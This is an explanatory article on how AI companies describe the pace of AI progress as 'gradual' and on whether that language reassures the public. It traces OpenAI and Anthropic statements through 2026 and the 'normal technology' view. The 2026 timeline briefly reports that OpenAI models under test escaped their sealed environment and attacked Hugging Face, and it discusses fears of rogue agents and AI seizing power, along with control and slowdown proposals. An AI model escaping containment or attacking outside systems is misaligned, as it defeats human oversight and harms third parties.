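# Gradual descriptions of AI progress, public alarm and the charge of complacency

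## What does it mean to call AI progress gradual?

AI companies often describe the arrival of very powerful AI as a smooth process that will give people time to adjust. The best-known statement of this view is *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Altman wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, was close, and that living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable". Critics say such language makes the public less wary. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it will not be. A friendlier commentary in the newsletter Faster, Please!, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, also treated the essay, including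 its title, as partly an attempt to persuade. Defenders of the gradual description reply that it is accurate and that alarm also does harm. Much of the disagreement arises because people can use "gradual" to make at least five different claims.

### Five claims in one word

"Gradual" can mean that progress is continuous, that progress is slow, that AI spreads slowly through society, that companies release their models in steps, or that life will stay ordinary. A person can believe any one of these and deny the next without contradiction.

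Progress is continuous when each new system lands roughly where one would have expected by extending the past trend. Forecasters typically use the word this way, as explained in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* by MIRI, a research institute whose writers warn about superintelligence. The response adds that people commonly misread "continuous" as "slow and gradual". By this definition, continuous progress can be fast. Between 2014 and 2018, programs that generate pictures of faces went from poor black-and-white images to near-photographs through a long run of papers that each improved a little on the last. A leap would break continuity. Katja Grace, whose definition appears in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online glossary of the field's rival terms, measures the size of a leap by the number of years of earlier progress it is worth.

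Whether progress counts as gradual depends on which trend one chooses. Someone who extrapolated from the technological progress of the 1700s would have missed the Industrial Revolution. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe, makes the related point that progress may look smooth in retrospect, once one knows which quantity to plot, but not to the people living through it.

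Calling progress slow is a claim about how long improvements take. It doesn't settle how fast the technology spreads, because a product that hardly improves can still gain users quickly. ChatGPT was two and a half years old when Altman wrote that hundreds of millions of people relied on it every day. Some of that growth came from better models, but ChatGPT could also have kept gaining users without improving.

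Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life, rather than its invention. Slow diffusion is central to the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology". Slow diffusion is compatible with any pattern of model releases. A laboratory could work in secret for five years and then release one far stronger system, and hospitals and courts might still need twenty years to make use of it.

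Iterative deployment is OpenAI's policy of releasing successive models, learning from how people use them, and letting society adapt. A company's public releases need not match what it has in house. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed internal data at OpenAI's rival Anthropic in autumn 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and the systems behind the acceleration included several that the company had not released. Small steps can also add up to a large change. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents steady, incremental improvement as an advantage for safety, but also predicts a world that will probably differ more from today's than today's does from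 the 1500s.

The remaining claim, that life will stay ordinary, could mean that little has changed or that life feels ordinary because people have got used to enormous changes. Altman mostly means the second. In the essay, he pictures people in the 2030s loving their families and swimming in lakes, but he also says the decade will probably be wildly different from any before it. He explains the calm by habit, since wonders soon become routine. In any case, a feeling of normality is weak evidence of safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose remarks appear in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares the situation to falling into a black hole. A traveller who crosses the boundary can never come back, but notices no change at the moment of crossing.

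### Three invented paths

The difference between "continuous" and "slow" is easiest to see with numbers. One common measure of AI ability is the length of task a system can do, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the time a human expert would need for a task at which the AI is predicted to succeed half the time. Suppose this length starts at one hour and follows one of the three invented paths below.

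| Path | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling (every four months) | 1 hour | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |
| Steady (one more hour each year) | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| Jump (flat, then one leap) | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 512 hours |

A task of 512 hours is about three months of full-time work. The doubling path is smooth and has no discontinuity by Grace's measure, yet it ends at the same point as the jump. Just over half of its total gain comes in the last four months, when the figure goes from 256 hours to 512. The steady path, which is probably closer to what most people picture when they hear "gradual", would need another 508 years to get there.

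The doubling path and the steady path are hard to tell apart early on. After four months, the AI can do tasks of 2 hours on the doubling path and 1 hour 20 minutes on the steady path. On the doubling path, it can do a day's work after one year and more than a week's work after two. Unlike the jump, the doubling path gives people warning, because anyone who knows the doubling time can calculate what comes next, but they may not use it.

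The invented rate is close to measured ones. METR (2026) estimated that task length doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days counting only models since 2023, and every 89 days counting only those since 2024. Over three years, these rates would multiply task length by roughly 48, 330 and 5,000. So people who agree that the curve is smooth can still make very different forecasts, depending on which period they extrapolate from. METR warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and that its current set cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

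The same measurements show why gains in ability do not translate directly into diffusion. METR mainly tests AI on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, so an AI that can complete eight-hour test tasks cannot simply take over a person's working day.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do. Superintelligence is well beyond that, and Bostrom's strong version would vastly exceed the combined intellect of everyone alive. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. Takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

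Timelines and takeoff are easy to confuse, and the confusion hides real disagreement. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, suspects that many people who are relaxed about catastrophe expect AGI within a few years but think it will take a very long time to transform the world. Such people would agree with the most worried forecasters about timelines but about almost nothing else. Cotra also points out that even what specialists call a "slow" takeoff leads from fully automated science to an unrecognisable world within years.

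"Slow" and "fast" have no agreed meaning in discussions of AI progress. Bostrom defines them by duration, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines them by economic growth. On his definition, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* also records, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest expansion in economic history. The forum writer Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complains that specialists say "slow" when they mean "smooth". A smooth takeoff may well be quicker in calendar time, because AI is already helping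 to build better AI along the way, and Raemon expects policymakers to think "slow" means they have more time.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Some writers reserve the term for a process with no human involvement. Altman calls the present arrangement, in which researchers use AI tools to speed up their own work on AI, a "larval version" of it.

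The singularity is the hardest of these words to define. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and "our models must be discarded". He was building on the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge expected the event between 2005 and 2030 and thought that its trigger would probably surprise even the researchers responsible. In this sense a gentle singularity is close to a contradiction, because Vinge said that nobody would have a curve they could follow smoothly through the event. Altman uses the word for something milder. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he declared in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in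 the singularity". According to the article, the transformation in this version begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week, objects that the executives who make such announcements have never defined the term.

### What public alarm consists of

Public alarm also combines perceived severity, or how bad a person thinks the outcome could be, with perceived nearness, or how soon they expect it. The two can change independently. Someone may believe that AI could end human life but place the danger two centuries away, while someone else may expect superintelligence in three years and look forward to it.

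Worry is a feeling, and it need not follow from believing that a risk is grave or close. People who believe both can still go about their week without thinking about it. Priority is where AI ranks among a person's concerns, so a voter who is worried about AI may still put rent or hospital waiting times first. Support for policy need not match any of these. A calm person may favour testing AI models before release for the same reasons they favour food inspection, while a frightened one may think that no law would help. Policy urgency is how soon and how strongly people want government to act. It is narrower than support, since many people support a measure without being in a hurry for it.

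The claim that gradual descriptions calm people is too vague to test as it stands. In his essay, Altman tells readers that superintelligence is near, which might make it seem closer to them, and that the passage will be manageable, which might make them worry less. A survey that measured only perceived nearness or only worry would miss the other effect.

### Framing effects

A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by how information is presented. Researchers distinguish two kinds of frame. Equivalency frames, as the overview *Framing Theory* explains, put logically identical content into different words. In the classic case, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between programmes against a deadly disease. Most people chose the safe option when told how many lives it would save, but most rejected it when told how many people would die. In an example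 from *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, a politician can report either that 100 families lost their homes each day last year or that 36,500 lost them over the whole year.

Emphasis frames select different considerations, each of them relevant and possibly all of them true. Journalism and political speech mostly work this way.

Writers can frame AI's doubling path by rewording the same facts or by choosing different ones. "Ability has doubled every four months, just as before" and "AI has gone from one hour of work to three months of work in three years" describe the same curve in different words. A writer who reports METR's doubling times and another who reports METR's warning that completing long test tasks is not the same as doing a job have chosen different facts. The distinction matters for judging a complaint of manipulation. If opinion shifts between two equivalent wordings, the wording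 caused the shift, because both groups of readers got the same information. If it shifts because readers saw different facts, they may have changed their minds for good reasons, and one has to ask what the writer left out. Most gradual framing of AI relies on selecting facts, though even Altman's essay mentions that whole classes of jobs will go away.

Whether the gradual description is accurate and whether it calms people are separate questions. A true description could soothe people who ought to be worried if they hear "smooth" and picture steady growth when progress is repeatedly doubling. A false one could leave everyone as anxious as before. A critic who proves that progress is fast therefore still needs evidence that readers felt reassured. Similarly, a company that proves its curve is smooth has not shown that the public understood how steeply a smooth curve can rise.

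## How have AI companies described the pace of change since 2019?

*How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in 2025, explains that in 2019 the company expected AGI to arrive at a single discontinuous moment, when systems that solved toy problems would turn into systems that changed the world. On that view, existing systems can teach little about the dangerous one to come, so a developer can only practise by handling each system with more caution than its abilities seem to deserve. OpenAI therefore withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early program for generating text, because it feared malicious uses, and released the program only in stages.

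By February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT, OpenAI had changed its mind. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, it wrote that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass regulation. It therefore committed itself to what it now calls iterative deployment. Although OpenAI preferred a gradual transition, it thought that an AGI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition with a slow start would probably go fast in its final stages. It promised to act as if the risks were existential, meaning they threatened humanity's survival, and said it might abandon continuous deployment if the dangers outweighed the benefits.

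That May, Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably outdo experts in most fields and carry out as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They suggested creating an international inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy, and said developers might agree to cap how much the most advanced AI could improve each year, an idea that returned in 2026. But they considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies and wanted regulators to leave weaker models alone. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023), the word "superintelligence" had never appeared on OpenAI's official blog before that year.

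### OpenAI's calmest year

Altman's tone softened in December 2024, when he said at The New York Times' DealBook Summit that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less". His audience had learned to treat AGI as the decisive event, but he now described it as one step among many.

OpenAI's safety page of March 2025 used the same idea to argue for releasing products. OpenAI reasoned that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment helps safety. The company called ChatGPT's release a Rorschach test for the field, because people who expected a leap saw it as a setback for safety, while those who expected smooth progress saw a chance to learn. The argument depends on lessons carrying over from one system to the next, and OpenAI conceded that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive"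 for later ones. It named three kinds of danger: people misusing AI, AI acting against human intentions, and rapid change disrupting society. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might restrict the model to trusted users or release only its outputs.

Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* that June. Despite its title, it opens by announcing that humanity is "past the event horizon", the point of no return around a black hole, and that "the takeoff has started". Altman thought that the field had already reached the hardest scientific insights. He wrote that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had arrived in 2025 and were already doing real cognitive work such as programming. Systems that could work out novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and robots that could do tasks in the physical world might follow in 2027. By 2030, one person would be able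 to get far more done than in 2020, and by 2035 the world might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonise space the next.

Altman expected several feedback loops to drive this. He noted that AI research would progress very differently if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month. The economic value of AI was funding more data centres. Once people had built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots might run the mines, trucks and factories that produced more robots, and then more chip plants and data centres. He expected the cost of intelligence to fall eventually to near the cost of electricity. Each loop makes progress faster, so Altman can't have meant that the change would be gentle because it was slow.

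It comes partly from the shape of the curve. Altman wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". After two years on the doubling path from the earlier example, the total gain is 63 hours, and the next year adds 448. A year later, those 448 hours look small beside the 3,584 that will come next. The same is true at every point on the curve, which is why Altman could ask readers to remember how wild near-AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020, and how ordinary the intervening years had felt. On the same path, each year brings eight times as much change as the year before.

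Altman's other reason for expecting a gentle transition was that people can adapt to almost anything. He pointed out that workers found new jobs after the Industrial Revolution. He wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many modern jobs were fake, and that today's workers might think the same of jobs in the far future. He expected growing wealth to let governments consider policies they could never afford before, and the social contract to change piece by piece. Of the five claims, the essay makes those about continuous progress and ordinary life, and Altman also expected institutions to change slowly while technology changes fast.

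He did warn that a small misalignment, or mismatch between what an AI does and what people want, could do great harm when multiplied across hundreds of millions of users. He called social media feeds an existing example of misaligned AI because they exploit people's short-term impulses against their long-term preferences. He proposed solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country would hold too much of it. The essay ends with the wish that humanity may pass through superintelligence "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully".

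Later in 2025, Altman told the venture capital firm a16z that AGI would "go whooshing by". According to Windows Central's *Altman predicts AGI will reshape society before we’re ready*, he added that "it won't actually be the singularity", because societies adapt better than people expect and the change would be more continuous than he had once thought. In the same interview, he said that he expected "some bad stuff" to happen and that the lack of a giant, frightening disaster so far did not mean one would never come.

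OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025) again described a milestone whooshing by, this time the Turing test, the old proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. Computers had learned to converse, and daily life had carried on. OpenAI expected day-to-day life to keep feeling "surprisingly constant" because habits change slowly. It also reported that within a few years AI had gone from software tasks that take a person seconds to tasks that take more than an hour, and it expected AI to handle tasks of days or weeks soon. The cost of a given level of intelligence had fallen by a factor of about 40 a year. The company called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and asked whether the whole field should slow down as it neared recursive self-improvement.

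OpenAI then described two schools of thought. One holds that AI is a normal technology and that ordinary policy tools will work because society has time to adapt. The other holds that superintelligence will develop and spread at unprecedented speed. OpenAI applied the first view to AI at roughly the level of the time, which it wanted to spread everywhere with little extra regulation and without fifty different sets of state rules. It applied the second to superintelligence, where it wanted to work closely with national governments on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

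A forecast of smooth progress can still be much too low, as OpenAI's forecasts for discoveries were. The company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Landymore (2026) noted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that by the end of November 2026, AI had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

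In OpenAI's anniversary post *Ten years* (11 December 2025), Altman wrote that he was almost certain the company would build superintelligence within another ten years. He also thought that in some sense daily life and the things people care about most "will change very little". Yet he wrote in the same post that AI had become part of the world at a scale and speed no earlier technology had matched. These statements are consistent if people can adopt a product very quickly without living very differently, but they rule out calling AI progress "gradual" in the sense that the technology spreads slowly.

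### Anthropic's faster story

In June 2025, the month of Altman's essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in The New York Times that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" for Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years. According to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*, he believed that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". Altman and Amodei were describing much the same technology, and each man's account of its pace fit his view of regulation. Extra rules for today's models seem unnecessary if AI leaves daily life mostly unchanged, but a ten-year ban on rules seems reckless if AI changes the world within two years.

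Amodei could be as hopeful as Altman. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, was about the good that AI might do in biology, neuroscience, economic development and peace, but the change it described was abrupt. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeated that essay's definition of "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could be only one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer.

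Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) was mainly about the risks of AI. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* listed among them AI seizing power for itself, autocratic states using it for repression and individuals building biological weapons. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the essay as a warning of civilisation-scale damage. Yet its case for urgency rests on continuous progress. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. Amodei used this smooth curve to argue that extremely capable AI was probably close, whereas Altman used one to suggest that the future would feel manageable.

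Amodei also wanted people to avoid "doomerism", which he defined as treating disaster as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In his view, sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 had provoked a backlash, and by 2026 politicians were mostly interested in AI's opportunities even though the danger was considerably closer. He asked only for limited rules at first, and stronger ones if evidence of imminent danger appeared. By mid-2026 he was stressing how much faster AI moved than political institutions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared those institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He noted that in four years AI had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

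### OpenAI changes its tone

OpenAI's public language became more like Anthropic's during 2026. On 6 April the company released a set of policy proposals for superintelligence and discussed them with an online audience (OpenAI, *Event Replay*, 2026). Altman said that progress was still accelerating and that extremely capable models were "very close now". The panel's most frequent concerns were cyberattacks and engineered pathogens. It argued that companies could no longer prevent these just by making their own models behave safely, because other developers would soon release comparable models openly.

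One of the OpenAI speakers compared the moment to early 2020, when the company's researchers were following the spread of COVID before most people took it seriously. The speaker remembered a long walk through the city at night, wearing a mask and watching people crowd into restaurants, when life felt totally normal. The speaker had not had that feeling so strongly again until now, when the models had already reached a new level and society had not absorbed them. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman had treated the normal feel of life as a reason to expect that people would cope, while this speaker treated it as a sign that they had not noticed what was coming.

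OpenAI's promises also became more conditional. In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman (2026) imagined widespread flourishing but added that the outcome was "not guaranteed". In autumn 2025, the company had set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that humans and machines would work in tandem instead, and called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026).

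Altman remained optimistic in July, calling the prospect of superintelligence "hugely positive, awesome for the world" in remarks quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. His podcast remark about being "in the singularity" came less than a year after he had said that AGI would not bring one. The interview came out days after OpenAI models under test had escaped their sealed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the slowdown included a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

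### The calls for a slowdown

In early September Pachocki asked for "extreme caution". *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reported his view that the current pace would lead to recursive self-improvement, and that AI development should go only as fast as confidence in its safety allowed. He favoured combining stronger safeguards with coordinated slowdowns when necessary. By then, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI's AI agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers worked.

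Later that month, Amodei (2026) made the most explicit demand yet, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also took the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could do catastrophic harm. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step.

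Amodei still thought he had been right to reject a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, he argued, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like doing psychology on bacteria. He thought current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. Even at the slower pace he wanted, he wrote, "progress will still seem fast".

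Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and OpenAI adopted the idea of embedded evaluators. He had already told employees that the company was open to slowing down but that he doubted competitors would coordinate, according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to the blogger Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The heads of four leading developers had now endorsed the same phrase, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. Musk thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For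 AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Altman developed his own proposal over the autumn. In September he told the United Nations Security Council that developers should train an AI system only if they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. In early November he wrote that the need for people to keep control of the future "should ultimately constrain AI progress", as The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reported. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described capabilities as "rapidly accelerating" and confirmed that the company had paused some training and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

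Both companies published major statements on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI favoured setting these thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It would rather "never build superintelligence" than give up human control to build it. Altman admitted on X that this was "not a natural position" for him: "I love technology, and I love technological acceleration, but I love people more" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

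The same day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one, and that the government could block models it judged unsafe. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, as Landymore noted. Amodei's proposal would restrict the speed of development, unlike Altman's limit on capability. In principle, a developer could approach Altman's limit as fast as it liked, provided that the safeguards were ready at each threshold.

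### Reassurance and warning in one document

Accurate quotations from the companies can be used to argue either that they were complacent or that they were sounding the alarm, and often the same text contains quotations for both arguments.

| Date | Text | Sense of "gradual" | Reassurance | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and Beyond* | Release in steps | People can work out what they want while the stakes are fairly low | A misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world |
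| Mar 2025 | OpenAI, *How we think about safety and alignment* | Continuous progress, release in steps | With capable enough AGI, almost any human problem seems solvable | Some failures could mean a permanent loss of human thriving |
| June 2025 | Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | Continuous progress, ordinary life | Society is resilient and learns quickly | Some things will go really wrong |
| Nov 2025 | OpenAI, *AI progress and recommendations* | Slow diffusion, ordinary life | More people will have fulfilling lives | The economic transition may be very difficult |
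| Jan 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Continuous progress | Humanity has the spirit to prevail | Political systems may lack the maturity to handle such power |
| Sept 2026 | Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | None | AI could cure most major diseases in 5–10 years | Within 6–12 months, rogue agents could take over the internet |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future* | None | Building smarter AI remains imperative | Systems far beyond human understanding may escape control |

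The reassurances and the warnings rarely contradict each other, because they are about different things. In the OpenAI texts of 2025, the calm passages are mostly about what the change will feel like, and the alarming ones are about how it could end. The balance between the two varies. Altman's June essay has several paragraphs on abundance and adaptation and gives much less space to the risks, while Amodei's January essay is almost entirely about the risks. Comparing only the essays' titles or the dangers they mention would hide this difference.

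None of these texts claims that AI itself will improve slowly. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, but this was a preference, not a prediction. The promise that daily life would hardly change was prominent in November and December 2025 but is missing from both companies' statements of 30 November 2026. Iterative deployment also became harder to sustain, because a company that pauses training or does not release its strongest model gives people fewer releases to learn from. OpenAI decided to publish its models' perplexity over time, although the figures were commercially sensitive, so that outsiders could follow its progress by a common measure.

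## Is AI a normal technology whose effects arrive slowly?

The most developed argument that AI's effects will be gradual comes from outside the AI companies, in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The essay predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if the models improve very quickly. It came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. Many writers on AI's future have since tried to find a position between the two.

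When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they mean that today's AI is a tool, not something like a new species. They also predict that people can stay in control of it for the foreseeable future without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They recommend that governments and companies treat it as a tool, because they think human choices will largely determine how much power AI systems get. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and they don't claim to know what comes after it. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when someone could usefully have planned for an industrial society but not for computers.

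### From a better model to a changed economy

The prediction of slow effects depends on a chain of four stages. Invention produces better AI methods, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. Innovation turns those methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and eventually organisations, laws and working habits adapt to them. Different things can slow each stage, so rapid invention need not lead to rapid effects. The table draws on examples from Narayanan's talks, including his World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

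| Stage | Electricity | AI in software | Typical brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Principles of electromagnetism | Language models that can write code | Computing power, new ideas |
| Innovation | Electrical appliances | Coding agents | Making products reliable |
| Early adoption | Factory owners swap steam power for electric power | Programmers try the agents and learn what works | Habits, training |
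| Adaptation | Production lines, new ways of hiring and training | Perhaps custom software for every team | Organisations, laws, professional rules |

Electricity is their main precedent. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. When owners replaced the engine with an electric one and left the rest alone, they gained little. The economic historian Paul David found that the productivity statistics showed hardly any benefit for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. The gains came when owners realised they could send electric power anywhere in the building and arrange the machines in the order of production. That required new buildings, more independent workers and different training, and each industry had to learn by trial and error what worked.

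Safety is one reason to expect something similar with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, since simple models are easier to check. A tool from the medical software company Epic illustrates the danger of more complex ones. It was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and did well in internal tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

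Learning in the real world also takes longer than learning in a simulation. AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on public roads can kill people. In offices, the obstacle is often tacit knowledge, which experienced staff have but nobody has written down.

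Standard tests of AI ability are a poor guide to how quickly AI's effects will arrive. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam mainly tests remembering and applying legal knowledge, which language models do very well. A lawyer's harder work, such as choosing a strategy, is difficult to test because it has no single right answer.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) applied the argument to programming. He divided a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can maintain and answer for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the job even before AI. On that estimate, a 30-day project has 10 days of coding, and an AI that codes ten times faster reduces the total only to 21 days. Even instantaneous coding would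 leave 20. The calculation holds only as long as AI can't also decide what to build and deliver the product, which people who expect faster change dispute.

Narayanan also presented measurements of reliability, which he considers the most common worry among people who deploy AI. An agent with 70% accuracy might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, so a firm could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on 30% of attempts at any task, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. Standard benchmarks give both agents the same score. His team measured how consistent agents were, how well they handled small changes in their environment, whether they could detect their own failures, and how much damage those failures did. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage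 points.

### What "normal" does not mean

Five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) to correct misreadings. They do not think that AI is trivial or that its social effects are predictable. AI companions and delusions encouraged by chatbots had already surprised most observers, while a widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived. They wrote that in an ideal world they would have called the essay simply "AI as Technology". Narayanan told Persuasion that "normal technology" does not mean "nothing to see here" and that AI may matter as much as past industrial revolutions.

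They also do not predict that AI's abilities will stop improving. Interest in their essay jumped in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, and they found this strange. They think neither one weak release nor one breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to the thesis.

The name has drawn objections even from people who like the argument. A law reviewer at Jotwell thought it could become a catchphrase like "surveillance capitalism", but expected it to invite misinterpretation, and noted that the argument does not extend to laws against harms AI is already causing. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that steady progress over a few decades to machines that can replace people in much of their work would be far from normal. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a November 2026 talk to educators, Watters (2026) objected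 to the rhetoric of the label itself. The complaint has some force, because a reader who sees only the title will probably picture something much milder than the electrification of the world.

### Why they prefer resilience

If AI is a normal technology, most of the defences against it belong outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar defences to help against AI systems that act against their users' intentions, along with ordinary engineering controls such as giving a system access only to what it needs. They call a catastrophe from such misaligned AI a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They argue that organisations will not hand important decisions to a system that has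 failed at small ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would be switched off long before anyone let it run a factory.

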